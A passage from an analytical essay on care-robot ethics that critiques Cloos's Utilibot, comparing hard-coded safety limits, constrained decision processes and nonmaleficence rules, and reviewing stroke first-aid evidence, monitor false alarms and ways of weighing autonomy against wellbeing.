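A designer could protect Leo with a rule that the robot never takes an oxygen mask off someone who needs it, even if it calculates that doing so would be best. Engineers have long used such limits, which the machine cannot override, to protect people. Cloos rejected this approach, which he called "hard coding", when he proposed the Utilibot.

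### The Care-O-bot

Cloos's example was the Care-O-bot, which Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, had equipped with spare sensors and restrictions on its movement.

If a hypothetical robot has two scanners that fail independently, each for one hour in every 1,000, both will be out of action for only one hour in a million. Steam from a kettle could blind both at once, so the engineers also have to look for shared causes of failure. Restricting movement limits the damage if the sensors fail anyway. A 100 kg robot has 50 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and only 12.5 at half that speed, whether or not it has recognized a person in front of it.

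The best argument for hard-coded rules is that they work even when the robot is wrong about the world. The Utilibot's particle filter could put the chance of a stroke at zero while the user was having one, but a speed limit would still hold if every probability in the Wellnet were wrong. Engineers can also test a speed limit before sale by driving the robot at a dummy, but they can't test a policy in every state that might arise in a real home.

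Robots with engineered safety also had a track record by the time Cloos wrote. Graf's *Dependability of Mobile Robots in Direct Interaction with Humans* describes three installations of museum and exhibition robots, one of which had run daily among visitors since March 2000 without noteworthy problems. But those robots entertained and informed people and didn't boil water or handle bleach. The later Care-O-bot 3 had an arm, which its designers put on a working side separate from the user's side, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *Safe Human-Robot Interaction*. *Robotic Home Assistant Care-O-bot 3* (Graf, Reiser and colleagues, 2009) says the robot passed objects to people on a tray.

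Motion limits don't help with dangers other than collisions, and these include most of the falls, poisonings and fires that worried Cloos. A robot that moves slowly can still mop just before breakfast and leave the floor wet. The University of York lists other safety functions for robots like the Care-O-bot, such as warning users that they have left an appliance on or missed their medicine, and points out that these only work if people engage with the robot. Cloos was therefore right that motion limits aren't enough, but this is a reason to add decision-making to the limits, not to replace them. The Utilibot's reactive layer could enforce a speed limit while the Wellnet decided when to mop.

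### The safety standard for personal robots

In 2005 there were safety standards for industrial robots but not for household robots. Hägele (2004), who worked on the Care-O-bot, had pointed out the same gap for robot assistants that physically interact with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) filled it nine years after Cloos's paper with ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. Manufacturers must eliminate hazards or reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", and the standard has sections on stopping, speed, force and the space in which a robot may operate. According to a consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, a moving robot must stop safely when it senses an obstacle and keep to a maximum speed that depends on its task.

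The standard also has a section on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, and BSI says that it sets requirements to make such decisions less likely. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, bases the required performance of a robot's safety controls on the severity of a possible injury, its probability, and whether the person could avoid it. Cloos's calculation uses much the same factors, but here engineers use them before the robot is sold, to decide how reliable its brakes must be, and the robot can't decide later that cleaning the floor justifies driving faster.

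The revision no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds sections on cyber security, data protection and the use of lifts. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. A webinar from the certification company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already dates the new edition 2026.

A Utilibot might fall outside both editions because it would diagnose strokes and give oxygen, and neither edition covers medical devices. ISO warned in 2014 that no complete, internationally recognized data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before it causes pain or injury, so a limit on force still involves some judgement. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid robots and found that most concerned physical safety, while much less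 work addressed standards, which were lagging behind the technology.

### A penalty can be outbid

Cloos's utility scale doesn't rule out risking the user's death. It only counts death as a loss of 2,000 points for a healthy user, from +1000 to −1000. Cloos sets no exchange rate between chores and health. If a designer makes a chore worth 2 points, and *p* is the chance that doing it kills the user, the robot will do it whenever

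2 − 2000*p* > 0

The robot therefore accepts any risk of death below 2/2000, or 0.1%. Because it does the chore every day, a risk just under this bound would give the user about a 31% chance of dying within a year (1 − 0.999^365). Mopping is far less dangerous than this, but the Utilibot's utility function would permit a chore that carried this much risk.

The scale also protects people less when they are already ill. A user with a fever of 104°F is at −800 and has only 200 points left to lose, so the robot would accept a risk of up to 1% for the same chore.

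A designer could try to fix this by changing the numbers. The planner could count the loss again on every later day. If each day counts for 98% as much as the one before, the loss from a healthy user's death grows to 100,000 points and the acceptable risk falls to 0.002% a day, or about 0.7% a year. The designer could also make the chore worth less. Reducing the acceptable risk to 1 in 10,000 a year would mean valuing the chore at about 0.00055 points. But then a 10-point penalty for a false emergency call would outweigh about 50 years of daily chores, so the change would distort decisions that have nothing to do with death.

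### Putting the limit into the decision process

A safety limit is a bound on risk or action that no amount of benefit can buy off. The Wellnet Planner could include one if its designers replaced its Markov decision process with a constrained one. A constrained MDP has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and adds a cost *C* with a ceiling *d* on its expected total. The planner looks for the policy that

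maximizes E[Σ R(s, a)]
subject to E[Σ C(s, a)] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, and the sums run over every step in some period, such as the days of a year. If C(s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* kills the user, then the expected total of *C* is the probability that the robot kills the user during the year, because the user can die only once. Setting *d* to 0.001 caps that probability at 0.1%.

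Suppose the robot can mop carefully, for 1.5 points and no risk, or quickly, for 2 points and a 0.05% risk of a fatal fall. With a penalty of 2,000 points for death, quick mopping scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot mops carefully. If the owner loves clean floors so much that both results are worth ten times as many points, quick mopping scores 20 − 1 = 19 and careful mopping scores 15, so the robot mops quickly.

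| | Original values | Values ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Careful every day; no risk | Quick every day; 17% risk of death in a year |
| Penalty and a 0.1% limit | Careful every day; no risk | Quick on two days, careful on the rest; 0.1% risk |

The designer could have produced nearly the same behaviour with a larger penalty. At the higher values, quick mopping gains 5 points for a 0.05% risk, so any penalty above 5/0.0005 = 10,000 points would have kept the robot careful. But the designer would have had to predict how much the owner would come to value clean floors. A limit caps the risk however large the benefit, whereas a fixed penalty lets the robot take more risk if the benefit grows enough.

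The limit works best alongside a penalty. On its own, it would give the robot no reason to reduce risk below the limit, and even at the original values the robot would mop quickly on two days a year because the limit allowed it. A limit on risk also depends on the estimate of *C*. If the Environment Network underestimates the danger of a wet floor, the robot will exceed the limit without detecting it, so a designer would still want the Care-O-bot's cruder limits on speed and force.

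### What a limit costs

Someone has to choose *d*. With a ceiling of 0.1% a year, a manufacturer with a million robots in use could expect up to 1,000 deaths a year, even though that ceiling seems strict for one household. A ceiling of zero would stop the robot from making tea, since boiling water always carries some risk. ISO's "acceptable level" requires a similar choice.

A limit can also forbid a rescue. Suppose the user is unconscious in a kitchen full of smoke, with a 40% chance of dying there. The robot can drag the user out, with a 2% chance of causing a fatal injury. A 0.1% limit on the chance that the robot causes a death would make it leave the user in the smoke. If the limit instead covered death from any cause, neither option would satisfy it, and the planner would have no permissible policy.

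In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan discuss a car that won't start if its driver has drunk too much. This lock prevents many deaths, but a woman who has had a few drinks may need the car to escape a violent partner. The lock could then lead to her death, because the car can't take her reason for driving into account.

A better limit for the smoke-filled kitchen would forbid the robot to raise anyone's risk of death more than slightly above what it would be if the robot did nothing. The robot could then drag the user out, because that lowers the user's risk from 40% to 2%. If the limit applied to each person separately, it would also protect Leo, since taking his mask would raise his risk of death from 89% to 100%. A utilitarian would object that Ruth loses a 45% chance of survival to preserve Leo's 11% chance. If the robot started the fire by leaving a burner on, the designer would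 have to decide whether the comparison with doing nothing begins before or after that mistake.

### Rules that a utilitarian could choose

Some defenders of rules are utilitarians themselves. The philosopher Bauer argues for a "two-level" machine, which has both established moral rules and a utility calculator, over a strict act utilitarian one. Bauer also argues that the two-level machine would keep the most important features of Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's design for a virtue-based machine and add benefits of its own.

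Even a fairly accurate robot can do worse by judging each case than by following a simple rule, if good exceptions to the rule are rare. Suppose a robot has a rule never to leave a lit burner unattended, and that in a year it has 1,000 occasions to break it. On 10 of them, breaking the rule would do 20 points of good. On the other 990, it would do 5 points of harm. A robot that judges each occasion correctly 95% of the time will, on average, break the rule on 9.5 of the good occasions, gaining 190 points, and on 49.5 of the bad ones, losing 247.5. It would do better to follow the rule every time. At 99% accuracy, it would gain 198 points and lose 49.5, so judging each case would be better. The two approaches do equally well at about 96% accuracy.

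This makes Bauer's proposal attractive for a household robot, but much depends on when the calculator may overrule the rules. If it may do so whenever it finds a better result, the machine is an act utilitarian that uses rules as shortcuts, much like HedonMed. If it may act only where no rule applies or the rules conflict, the rules work more like limits. Even then, they are justified by the welfare they produce. A designer who concluded that a rule against harvesting organs lowered total welfare would have to remove it, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks donors have a right to their organs.

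In *Moral Challenges for Bauer’s Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (AMA stands for artificial moral agent), Serafimova (2022) objects that Bauer's machine and Howard and Muntean's both face serious problems, though in different ways. Serafimova traces these problems to the complicated relation between human cognition and moral reasoning, and is particularly concerned about analogies between human morality and its replication in machines.

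The two-level theory shows why such analogies can mislead. People need rules partly to guard against their own selfishness, whereas a robot with no self-interest needs rules to guard against errors caused by a dirty camera or a missing variable. This difference is a good reason not to copy the human list of rules, but it doesn't refute the argument from miscalculation, which applies to any agent that makes enough mistakes.

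### Why "do no harm" is hard to specify

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, warn against simply programming human morality into robots. They compare robots to search-and-rescue dogs, which people train for particular tasks without expecting them to judge whose life to save first. They start instead from the medical ethics principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". Unlike an expected-utility calculation, this principle gives priority to not causing harm directly, so it forbids killing one person to save five.

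They argue that healthcare robots need this rule because of what they call the Partnership Principle, under which people may work with an autonomous robot only if they have good reason to believe it won't violate their own obligations. A nurse who must not injure patients can't escape this duty by handing the work to a machine. The principle has exceptions, especially when the possible harm is trivial, as when a robot vacuum bumps a visitor's toe.

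Before programming the rule, a designer must decide, among other things, which harms the robot is responsible for. A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, though it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it hears someone fall. Omissions can also count as causing harm. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows, not merely allowed it.

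The designer also needs a catalogue of harms, which Hutler and colleagues call a harm ontology. One member of the group is developing a version that connects objects in a scene with the vulnerabilities of the people there, because how dangerous an object is depends on who is near it. A cleaning robot can brush past most shoppers without harming them, but it could seriously injure an elderly person by knocking away a walking stick. The catalogue also has to include emotional harm, since some elderly people grow as attached to robot pets as to real ones.

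Even a complete catalogue of harms wouldn't settle which ones matter in a given task. A surgical robot has to treat the planned incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as unacceptable, although both are wounds. A home robot may have to stop a small child from swallowing a button, but not a competent adult from taking a risk. Hutler and colleagues consider other choices, such as how much privacy to give up for facial recognition, to be political and think democratic institutions should make them.

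The principle of nonmaleficence can also forbid useful help. In one example from Hutler and colleagues, a surgeon could attempt a risky operation to save a patient's limb, but the patient might end up worse off if it failed. They say nonmaleficence would suggest not operating. Many patients would want the surgeon to try, but a constrained MDP with a strict ceiling would also rule out the operation. Hutler and colleagues don't claim that the principle is sufficient, and medical ethics balances it against the duty to help and respect for the patient's wishes. But a robot that did this balancing would again be weighing considerations case by case.

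### Keeping robots out of moral decisions

If the rules are this hard to write, designers could avoid the situations that need them. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues that this is the more responsible choice. Sharkey thinks much of the work on "ethical" robots is really about safety. In one experiment, Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot that simulated the results of its possible moves and blocked another robot, which stood in for a person, from falling into a hole. When two stand-ins headed for the hole, the robot sometimes wavered between them. The researchers called it "minimally ethical", but its programmers had set its preferences, and it could deal with only that one situation. In later work, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst programmed a robot to mislead a stand-in human as easily as they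 had programmed one to help.

Sharkey holds that a situation calls for moral competence when it is ambiguous, depends on understanding the people involved, and has no single correct answer. Examples include a robot bartender deciding whether to refuse a customer and a care robot deciding what an elderly person may do. By this test, choosing a safe time to mop is a safety problem, while deciding whether to call an ambulance for a user who has asked the robot not to is a moral one. Sharkey also worries that calling a machine ethical makes it easier for the people who built and deployed it to forget their own responsibility.

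Part of this argument depended on the robots of 2017, each of which could handle only a narrow range of cases. That objection no longer holds, because the models that Han and colleagues tested could choose between actions in thousands of household scenes. But those models were still unreliable, since they chose wrongly most of the time when their instructions conflicted with their usual preferences.

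Formosa and Ryan defend building moral machines for some purposes. They were answering Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who want safe machines instead of moral ones, but their reply also bears on Sharkey's proposal. They agree that a toaster or a lift door needs only to be safe. In their view, safety is not enough in three kinds of case, if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable:

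- The machine would allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside a robot that is merely designed not to push people in.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient chooses not to take a medicine.

The river case is the weakest, because a machine can prevent harm without moral reasoning, as a smoke alarm does. The triage case is stronger, though a hospital could decide on the order of treatment beforehand and have the robot follow it. Formosa and Ryan would probably still call that robot a simple moral agent if it represented the rule, since they apply the term to a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. Sharkey would probably call it a machine following its programmers' decision, so the two sides disagree partly about what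 "moral agent" means.

In medicine, the disagreement is about more than terminology. A robot designed only for safety would keep urging the patient to take the pill, and limits on its speed or force wouldn't determine when it should stop. Robbins has suggested restricting a machine's surroundings instead, as when a dishwasher washes dishes inside a box. Formosa and Ryan reply that this often gives up much of the benefit, as it would with a care robot, which couldn't care for anyone from inside a box.

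In a home, however, there is often time to ask. If a patient refuses a pill, the robot can report the refusal and leave the decision to the patient and a nurse, who can talk half an hour later. Sharkey's proposal fits this case well. It fails when two people collapse and the robot is alone with them, a situation that can be ruled out only by keeping the robot out of the home.

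## Whether a robot can tell what is good for a person

A robot that maximizes welfare, or keeps harm below a limit, first has to determine how well someone is doing. Utilibot 1.0 would use its health scale for this. Cloos thought the scale was not arbitrary because the best vital signs are the same for all humans.

### Testing the health scale

Temperature is the easiest vital sign to check, because Cloos gives two scores for it: −800 at 104°F and −1000 at 108°F, which he treats as fatal. If a normal 98.6°F scores +1000 and the score falls in a straight line to −1000 at 108°F, it drops about 213 points per degree. The score at 104°F would then be about −150, which is 650 points above Cloos's figure.

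He offered −800 only as an example, and a scale doesn't have to be a straight line, but his falls faster below 104°F than above it, when it should do the opposite. The score falls 1,800 points over the 5.4 degrees from normal to 104°F, or 333 per degree, but only 50 per degree over the last four degrees before death. On these averages, preventing a rise from 99°F to 100°F is worth more than six times as much as preventing one from 106°F to 107°F.

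Expected utility is a stricter test, because a score implies how much risk of death is worth taking to escape a condition. If a treatment kills the user with probability *p* and otherwise restores perfect readings, its expected score is 1000 − 2000*p*. This equals the fever's score of −800 when *p* is 0.9, so the robot should prefer a treatment with an 89% chance of killing the user to leaving the fever alone. With the straight line, it should accept any risk up to about 57%. Adding up scores over many days would make the robot more cautious, since death, unlike a fever, is permanent, but its choice would depend on how many days it counted.

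A designer could get a more defensible score by asking the user what risk of death they would accept to be rid of the fever at once. A user who would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk is in effect scoring the fever at 999.8. Another user with the same temperature might accept 1 in 1,000, which gives 998. These scores reflect attitudes to risk, which a thermometer can't measure.

The best readings also vary from person to person. Cloos takes a blood pressure of 120/80 as optimal. But in *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) warn doctors not to lower the upper figure below 140 after successfully removing a clot from a large artery at the front of the brain. In one trial, aiming for less than 120 over the first three days left more patients with major disability.

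Similarly, a robot that treated 98% blood oxygen as ideal for everyone would record a more dangerous treatment as an improvement for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The American Heart Association (2024), in first-aid guidelines written with the American Red Cross, warns against raising these patients' blood oxygen above 92%. In a study of 214 such patients on their way to hospital, 2 died in the group whose oxygen paramedics adjusted to a target of 92%, and 11 died in the group on high-flow oxygen.

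Cloos could set different targets for different users, since his robot would already take a medical history and a personal baseline. That would be a sensible fix, but the targets would then come from clinical trials and medical judgement rather than from facts about the species.

### Aspirin and oxygen for a stroke

If the Utilibot detected a stroke, it would give the user a chewable aspirin and oxygen. Cloos took both treatments from a 1997 manual of advanced cardiac life support. He wrote that aspirin during a stroke "greatly reduces the risk of reinfarction". Doctors mostly use "reinfarction" to mean a second heart attack, so he may have carried over advice about heart attacks.

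Aspirin helps after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain, but the benefit is small. Prabhakaran and colleagues base their advice on two large trials. In the International Stroke Trial, which had 19,435 patients, 11.3% of those on aspirin died or had another stroke, compared with 12.4% of those not on aspirin. In the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial, which had 20,000, the figures were 5.3% and 5.9%. Doctors in both trials started aspirin within 48 hours of the stroke, so there is usually time for a brain scan first.

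The scan matters because some strokes are bleeds, which aspirin can make worse. The Cleveland Clinic says about 15% of strokes are bleeds and tells people at home not to take aspirin. GPnotebook's *CVA (acute, aspirin in)* reports that British guidance is to give aspirin within 24 hours, but only after imaging has ruled out a bleed. Patients who have trouble swallowing should get it rectally or through a tube. A robot that gave such a patient a tablet to chew could make them choke.

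A rough calculation supports waiting for the scan before giving aspirin. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 stroke patients have a bleed, and that aspirin saves about 10 of the other 920 from death or another stroke (11 per 1,000). If waiting lost a tenth of this benefit, giving aspirin immediately would help one more person. But it would do more harm than good if it seriously injured just two of the 80 with a bleed. The Decision Network could have made this calculation, but Cloos had already fixed the response.

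For a heart attack, the aspirin is reasonable. The American Heart Association says that first-aiders may encourage an alert adult with chest pain to chew 162–325 mg, unless the person is allergic or a health professional has advised against it. If there is any doubt, it is reasonable to wait for the ambulance. But strokes and heart attacks can look alike on a heart trace, so a robot that relied heavily on the trace could confuse a heart attack with a stroke, for which aspirin may be dangerous.

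The evidence for oxygen is weaker still. *Effect of routine low-dose oxygen supplementation* (Roffe, 2017) describes the Stroke Oxygen Study (SO2S), which divided 8,003 patients into three groups of about equal size. One group received oxygen continuously for 72 hours, another on three nights, and the third only if clinically needed. After 90 days, the patients on routine oxygen were no less disabled than the others. *Mechanical ventilation in patients with acute ischaemic stroke* classes the low doses used in the study as safe but ineffective. It also reports that the patients included 6,555 with ischaemic strokes, 588 with bleeds and 292 who turned out not to have had a stroke, so even hospital doctors sometimes treat the wrong condition.

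Higher doses may do harm. *The Stroke Oxygen Pilot Study* describes a trial of 45 litres of oxygen a minute for eight hours. It ended early, after 86 patients, because 20% of those on oxygen had died, compared with 8% of those breathing room air. The trial was too small to establish the size of the danger. The current American recommendation, given in Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), is not to give extra oxygen to ischaemic stroke patients whose blood already has enough and who can't have a clot removed.

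Patients who can have the clot removed may be an exception. In a Chinese trial of 282 such patients, those who breathed pure oxygen at 10 litres a minute for four hours ended up less disabled than those who received a sham treatment. Prabhakaran and colleagues call this promising but want larger trials in more varied populations. A household robot couldn't use this finding, because it can't tell whether the user has a removable clot. The American Heart Association also doesn't recommend giving heart attack patients oxygen in hospital unless their blood oxygen is low.

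Cloos's plan to give oxygen matched common practice. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Stroke Oxygen Study (SO2S)*, many British emergency departments routinely gave stroke patients oxygen, whatever their blood oxygen level, and no randomized trials supported the national guidance. The study's main results came out 12 years after his paper. But a mistaken habit is more dangerous in a robot that acts alone. A paramedic may learn of a change from a colleague or a refresher course, whereas every Utilibot would go on giving oxygen until someone changed its software. Cloos suggested updating the robot's databases of medicines and poisons online, but didn't say how its emergency actions would change.

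Updates alone would not be enough, because much of even current medical advice is uncertain. None of the 179 recommendations in the American first-aid guidelines rests on the highest grade of evidence, and 78 rest on expert opinion. The robot should therefore store "oxygen helps in a stroke" as a probability, just as it stores the chance of a fall on a wet floor. It could then compare the treatment's likely benefit with its likely harm, and revise the probability after a new trial instead of having to replace a rule.

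Calling for help is much better supported. The American guidelines recommend calling the emergency services immediately if anyone suspects a stroke. Resuscitation Council UK's *First aid guidelines* (2025) advises calling early, ideally on speakerphone, and using only medicines one has been trained to use. A better Utilibot would call, let the dispatcher hear and question the user, send the vital signs, and withhold aspirin until a person with medical training asked for it.

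### What a monitor can detect

The robot must first recognize the emergency. Cloos expected it to combine vital signs, risk factors and symptoms to reach conclusions "with a high degree of certitude". First-aiders recognize a stroke mainly by a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. None of these is a vital sign, so the robot would need to watch and listen to the user as well as read the body monitor.

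Low blood sugar can also cause slurred speech and confusion, and the American guidelines suggest measuring blood sugar in a suspected stroke if this doesn't delay the emergency call. The NASA monitor in Cloos's design doesn't measure blood sugar, so the robot could mistake a treatable drop for a stroke.

The monitor's readings can be wrong too. Many watches and fitness bands include a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Movement, temperature and surrounding light can distort the result, and oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin. In two large hospital studies cited by the American Heart Association, oximeters missed low blood oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A robot could therefore give a Black user and a white user different care even if they had the same utility function, because it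 would more often wrongly conclude that the Black user was well.

Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms, because emergencies are rare. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 older people each wear a stroke detector that gives one result a day, and 10 of them have a stroke in a year. If the detectors catch 90% of strokes and raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, they produce 9 true alarms and about 3,650 false ones over the year, so only about one alarm in 400 is real.

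In the earlier stroke example, calling an ambulance was worthwhile when the probability of a stroke exceeded about 3%. An alarm from this detector raises the probability to only 0.25%, so the robot should check further before calling. Suppose it asks the user to smile, raise both arms and repeat a sentence, and that 80% of people having a stroke fail this test, compared with 5% of the others. About 7 true alarms and 183 false ones remain, and the probability of a stroke is now 3.8%, just high enough to justify a call.

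The extra check cuts calls from about 3,660 a year to 190, but the robot now misses nearly 3 of the 10 strokes, up from 1 with the detector alone. A designer can reduce calls without missing more strokes only by building a better detector, not by choosing better utilities. The same tradeoff applies to watches that detect falls or irregular heart rhythms.

Chest pain raises the probability of a heart attack less than people might expect. Among people who go to American emergency departments with chest pain not caused by an injury, about 1% of those aged 18 to 44 are having a heart attack, rising to 4% of those aged 80 or over. A robot that checked on everyone who felt a twinge at home would probably find an even lower share, because it would include people who weren't worried enough to go to hospital.

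### What the readings leave out

Even if the robot overcame all these problems and read the user's body perfectly, it could still misjudge wellbeing, which Cloos defines as full functioning, because of the measurements he chose for version 1.0. If it kept the user lightly sedated in bed, with ideal blood pressure, temperature and breathing, the score could come close to +1000. The same user would score lower while dancing at a granddaughter's wedding, flushed and out of breath, although by Cloos's definition the dancing should count as greater wellbeing.

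The health scale leaves out pleasure. It also leaves out autonomy, a person's control over their own life. Under the American first-aid guidelines, helpers should introduce themselves, ask for consent, and respect a refusal from anyone who is alert and able to decide. The Utilibot's emergency routine has no such step. If a user who understood the risk pushed the oxygen mask away, the refusal would count on the health scale only through its effect on the user's vital signs.

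Privacy and dignity are harder to detect with sensors. A camera in the bathroom would help the robot notice falls, so a robot using a health scale would always favour installing one, however much the user hated being watched. An incontinent user may care a great deal whether the robot mentions the wet sheets in front of visitors, although this harms nobody's health.

If a designer added these values to the utility function, each would need a number that no medical reading could supply.

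### A care robot with two scores

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the pill. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for a care worker who checks the log several times a week, or report it to the care worker immediately.

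Their program scores autonomy separately from wellbeing. The autonomy scores are:

| What the robot does | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys the resident's instruction | 1 |
| Only records the incident | 0.5 |
| Acts when the resident has given no instruction | 0 |
| Follows up with another reminder | −0.1 × number of follow-ups |
| Disobeys the resident, or reports to the care worker | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains the resident | −1 |

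The ranking is mostly sensible, but the gaps between the scores are as much a matter of judgement as Cloos's −800. Seven follow-ups score as badly as disobeying the resident, and eleven score worse than physical restraint. Few residents would agree that being asked an eleventh time whether they have taken their pill is worse than being held down. Reporting a missed dose scores the same as disobeying an order, although a resident who had agreed to such reports might not mind them.

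The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has already missed. For a first missed dose, the formula makes recording worth about −0.52 if the medicine is a painkiller, −0.82 if it is for blood pressure, and −0.97 if it is insulin. Reporting gets the same number with a plus sign. Ramanayake and Nallur don't add the two scores together, but a simple utilitarian robot would, with these results:

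| Missed medicine | Record it | Report it | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0.5 − 0.52 = −0.02 | −0.7 + 0.52 = −0.18 | Record |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 − 0.82 = −0.32 | −0.7 + 0.82 = 0.12 | Report |
| Insulin | 0.5 − 0.97 = −0.47 | −0.7 + 0.97 = 0.27 | Report |

This looks reasonable and matches the expert opinion that Ramanayake and Nallur used for these cases. But if autonomy counted about 36% more than wellbeing, the robot would only record the missed blood pressure pill. Only some residents would want that weight, so someone has to choose the weight before the formula can determine what is good for a particular person.

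Ramanayake and Nallur use a more cautious method. Their robot starts with two rules: don't disobey the user, and report a dose that the resident acknowledged but didn't take. It may break a rule only if similar cases judged by a care practitioner with over ten years' experience support the action, and the action fits the robot's "character". The character consists of three settings for how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. A care home could change these settings without rewriting the rules.

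They tried four robot characters in six cases. All four reported a missed dose of insulin immediately, because the practitioner's judgements agreed with the rule. The characters differed over a missed painkiller. One that favoured autonomy and accepted risk eventually just recorded it, and one that favoured wellbeing eventually called the care worker. A third favoured autonomy but avoided risk, so it kept reminding the resident, even though the autonomy setting was meant to protect the resident's freedom.

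Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. They were rating whether each robot's behaviour suited its character, its rules and the expert opinion it had, not whether a resident would be better off. No resident took part, and Ramanayake and Nallur say they deliberately simplified the system and don't intend it for real use.

Keeping the scores separate is still an improvement on the Utilibot's single scale. If a daughter asks why the robot called a nurse, the program can show that it put her father's wellbeing ahead of his autonomy, and she can dispute that choice. She couldn't learn this from a single total of 0.12. The resident is probably the best person to choose the settings, before any dispute arises, though Ramanayake and Nallur describe the care home as choosing them.

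### Questionnaires and moments of pleasure

Cloos planned to deal with pleasure in version 2.0, partly by giving the user the RAND 36-item health survey. The survey produces eight scores from 0 to 100, for matters such as pain, energy, physical functioning and emotional wellbeing, but it doesn't provide weights for combining them. Suppose a new exercise routine raises a user's physical functioning from 60 to 70 but lowers their energy from 50 to 45. The user has gained 5 points overall if the two scores count equally, but has lost 5 if energy counts three times as much.

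People also adjust their answers to their circumstances. Someone who has used a wheelchair for 20 years may report being as happy as a neighbour who can walk. Their life may really be that good, or they may have stopped hoping for things that a better wheelchair would make possible. A robot that relied only on their answer might not suggest a better wheelchair.

Experienced utility, Kahneman's measure, avoids some of these problems by adding up how good or bad each moment feels. But it can conflict with what people remember and choose. Suppose the robot supervises painful exercises for a stiff shoulder. A short session lasts 10 minutes at −6 per minute, for a total of −60. A long session adds 5 minutes of gentler stretching at −2 per minute, bringing the total to −70. The short session is better by experienced utility.

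Kahneman's own research found that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. If the user's memory averages the worst moment and the last one, the user will remember the short session as −6 and the long one as −4. The user would then prefer to repeat the long session, even though it contained more pain. A robot that maximized the sum of the moment-by-moment scores would overrule that preference, while one that relied on a questionnaire would follow it. Cloos wanted to use both measures and didn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

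The robot would also have to find out how its user feels from moment to moment. Asking every half hour would be accurate at first, but the repeated questions would eventually make the user feel worse. Monitoring vital signs is less intrusive, but a racing pulse can come from terror, delight or climbing stairs. The robot could learn one user's patterns by comparing the readings with occasional answers about how they feel, though this would probably work better for strong feelings than for mild contentment.

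### Comparing two people's welfare

Version 3.0 adds another person, which creates a problem that better sensors may not solve. Utilities inferred from someone's choices have no natural unit. If the robot doubled all of Leo's scores, it would predict the same choices for him, because the doubled scores would rank every option and gamble in the same order. But doubling them would also double his influence on any sum that included Ruth.

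In the earlier example, vacuuming at seven each morning gave Ruth 3 points and took 2 from Leo, who works nights. If Leo's scores are doubled, he loses 4 points and the robot should stop. We can't tell from Leo's own choices which set of scores is right.

Cloos avoids the question by giving everyone the same range on the health scale, so any healthy person who dies loses 2,000 points. Treating people equally in this way is attractive, but it is a moral decision rather than a measurement. If Ruth could expect 40 more good years and Leo 10, most utilitarians would say that Ruth had more welfare to lose.

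Using the same range for everyone's pleasure would cause a different distortion. Suppose Ruth's moods swing between despair and joy, while Leo is nearly always calm. If the robot fits both their ranges to one scale, a slight irritation for Leo could count as much as misery for Ruth. Questionnaires don't remove the problem, because two people who tick "moderate" pain may not feel the same amount.

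People still make rough comparisons all the time. They can tell that a broken leg is worse for Leo than a missed television programme is for Ruth. A robot could make the same judgement from ordinary evidence about human bodies and lives. Comparison is hardest in the small, everyday conflicts that a household robot would meet most often, because the two sides are close and a slight change of scale reverses the answer.

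Cloos suggested game theory for version 3.0, and one part of it can avoid the comparison. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that gives the largest product of the two people's gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement. Suppose that without an agreement nobody vacuums, and that Ruth and Leo are considering two times when he is awake:

| Time | Ruth's gain | Leo's gain | Sum | Sum if Leo's scores triple | Product |
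|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 p.m. | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The sum is higher for 3 p.m. on the original scores, but higher for 6 p.m. if Leo's scores triple. The product is higher for 3 p.m. in both cases, because tripling his scores triples both products. The robot could therefore use the product to choose a time without deciding how Leo's feelings compare with Ruth's.

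But a robot that used Nash's rule would no longer be maximizing total welfare. It would also favour whoever could more easily live without an agreement. If Ruth could hire a cleaner and Leo couldn't, she would have less to gain from agreeing, and the rule would tend to give her better terms. A utilitarian would reject that advantage, since Ruth's welfare doesn't matter more than Leo's just because she can manage without an agreement.

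## Whether a robot can foresee results and carry out household tasks

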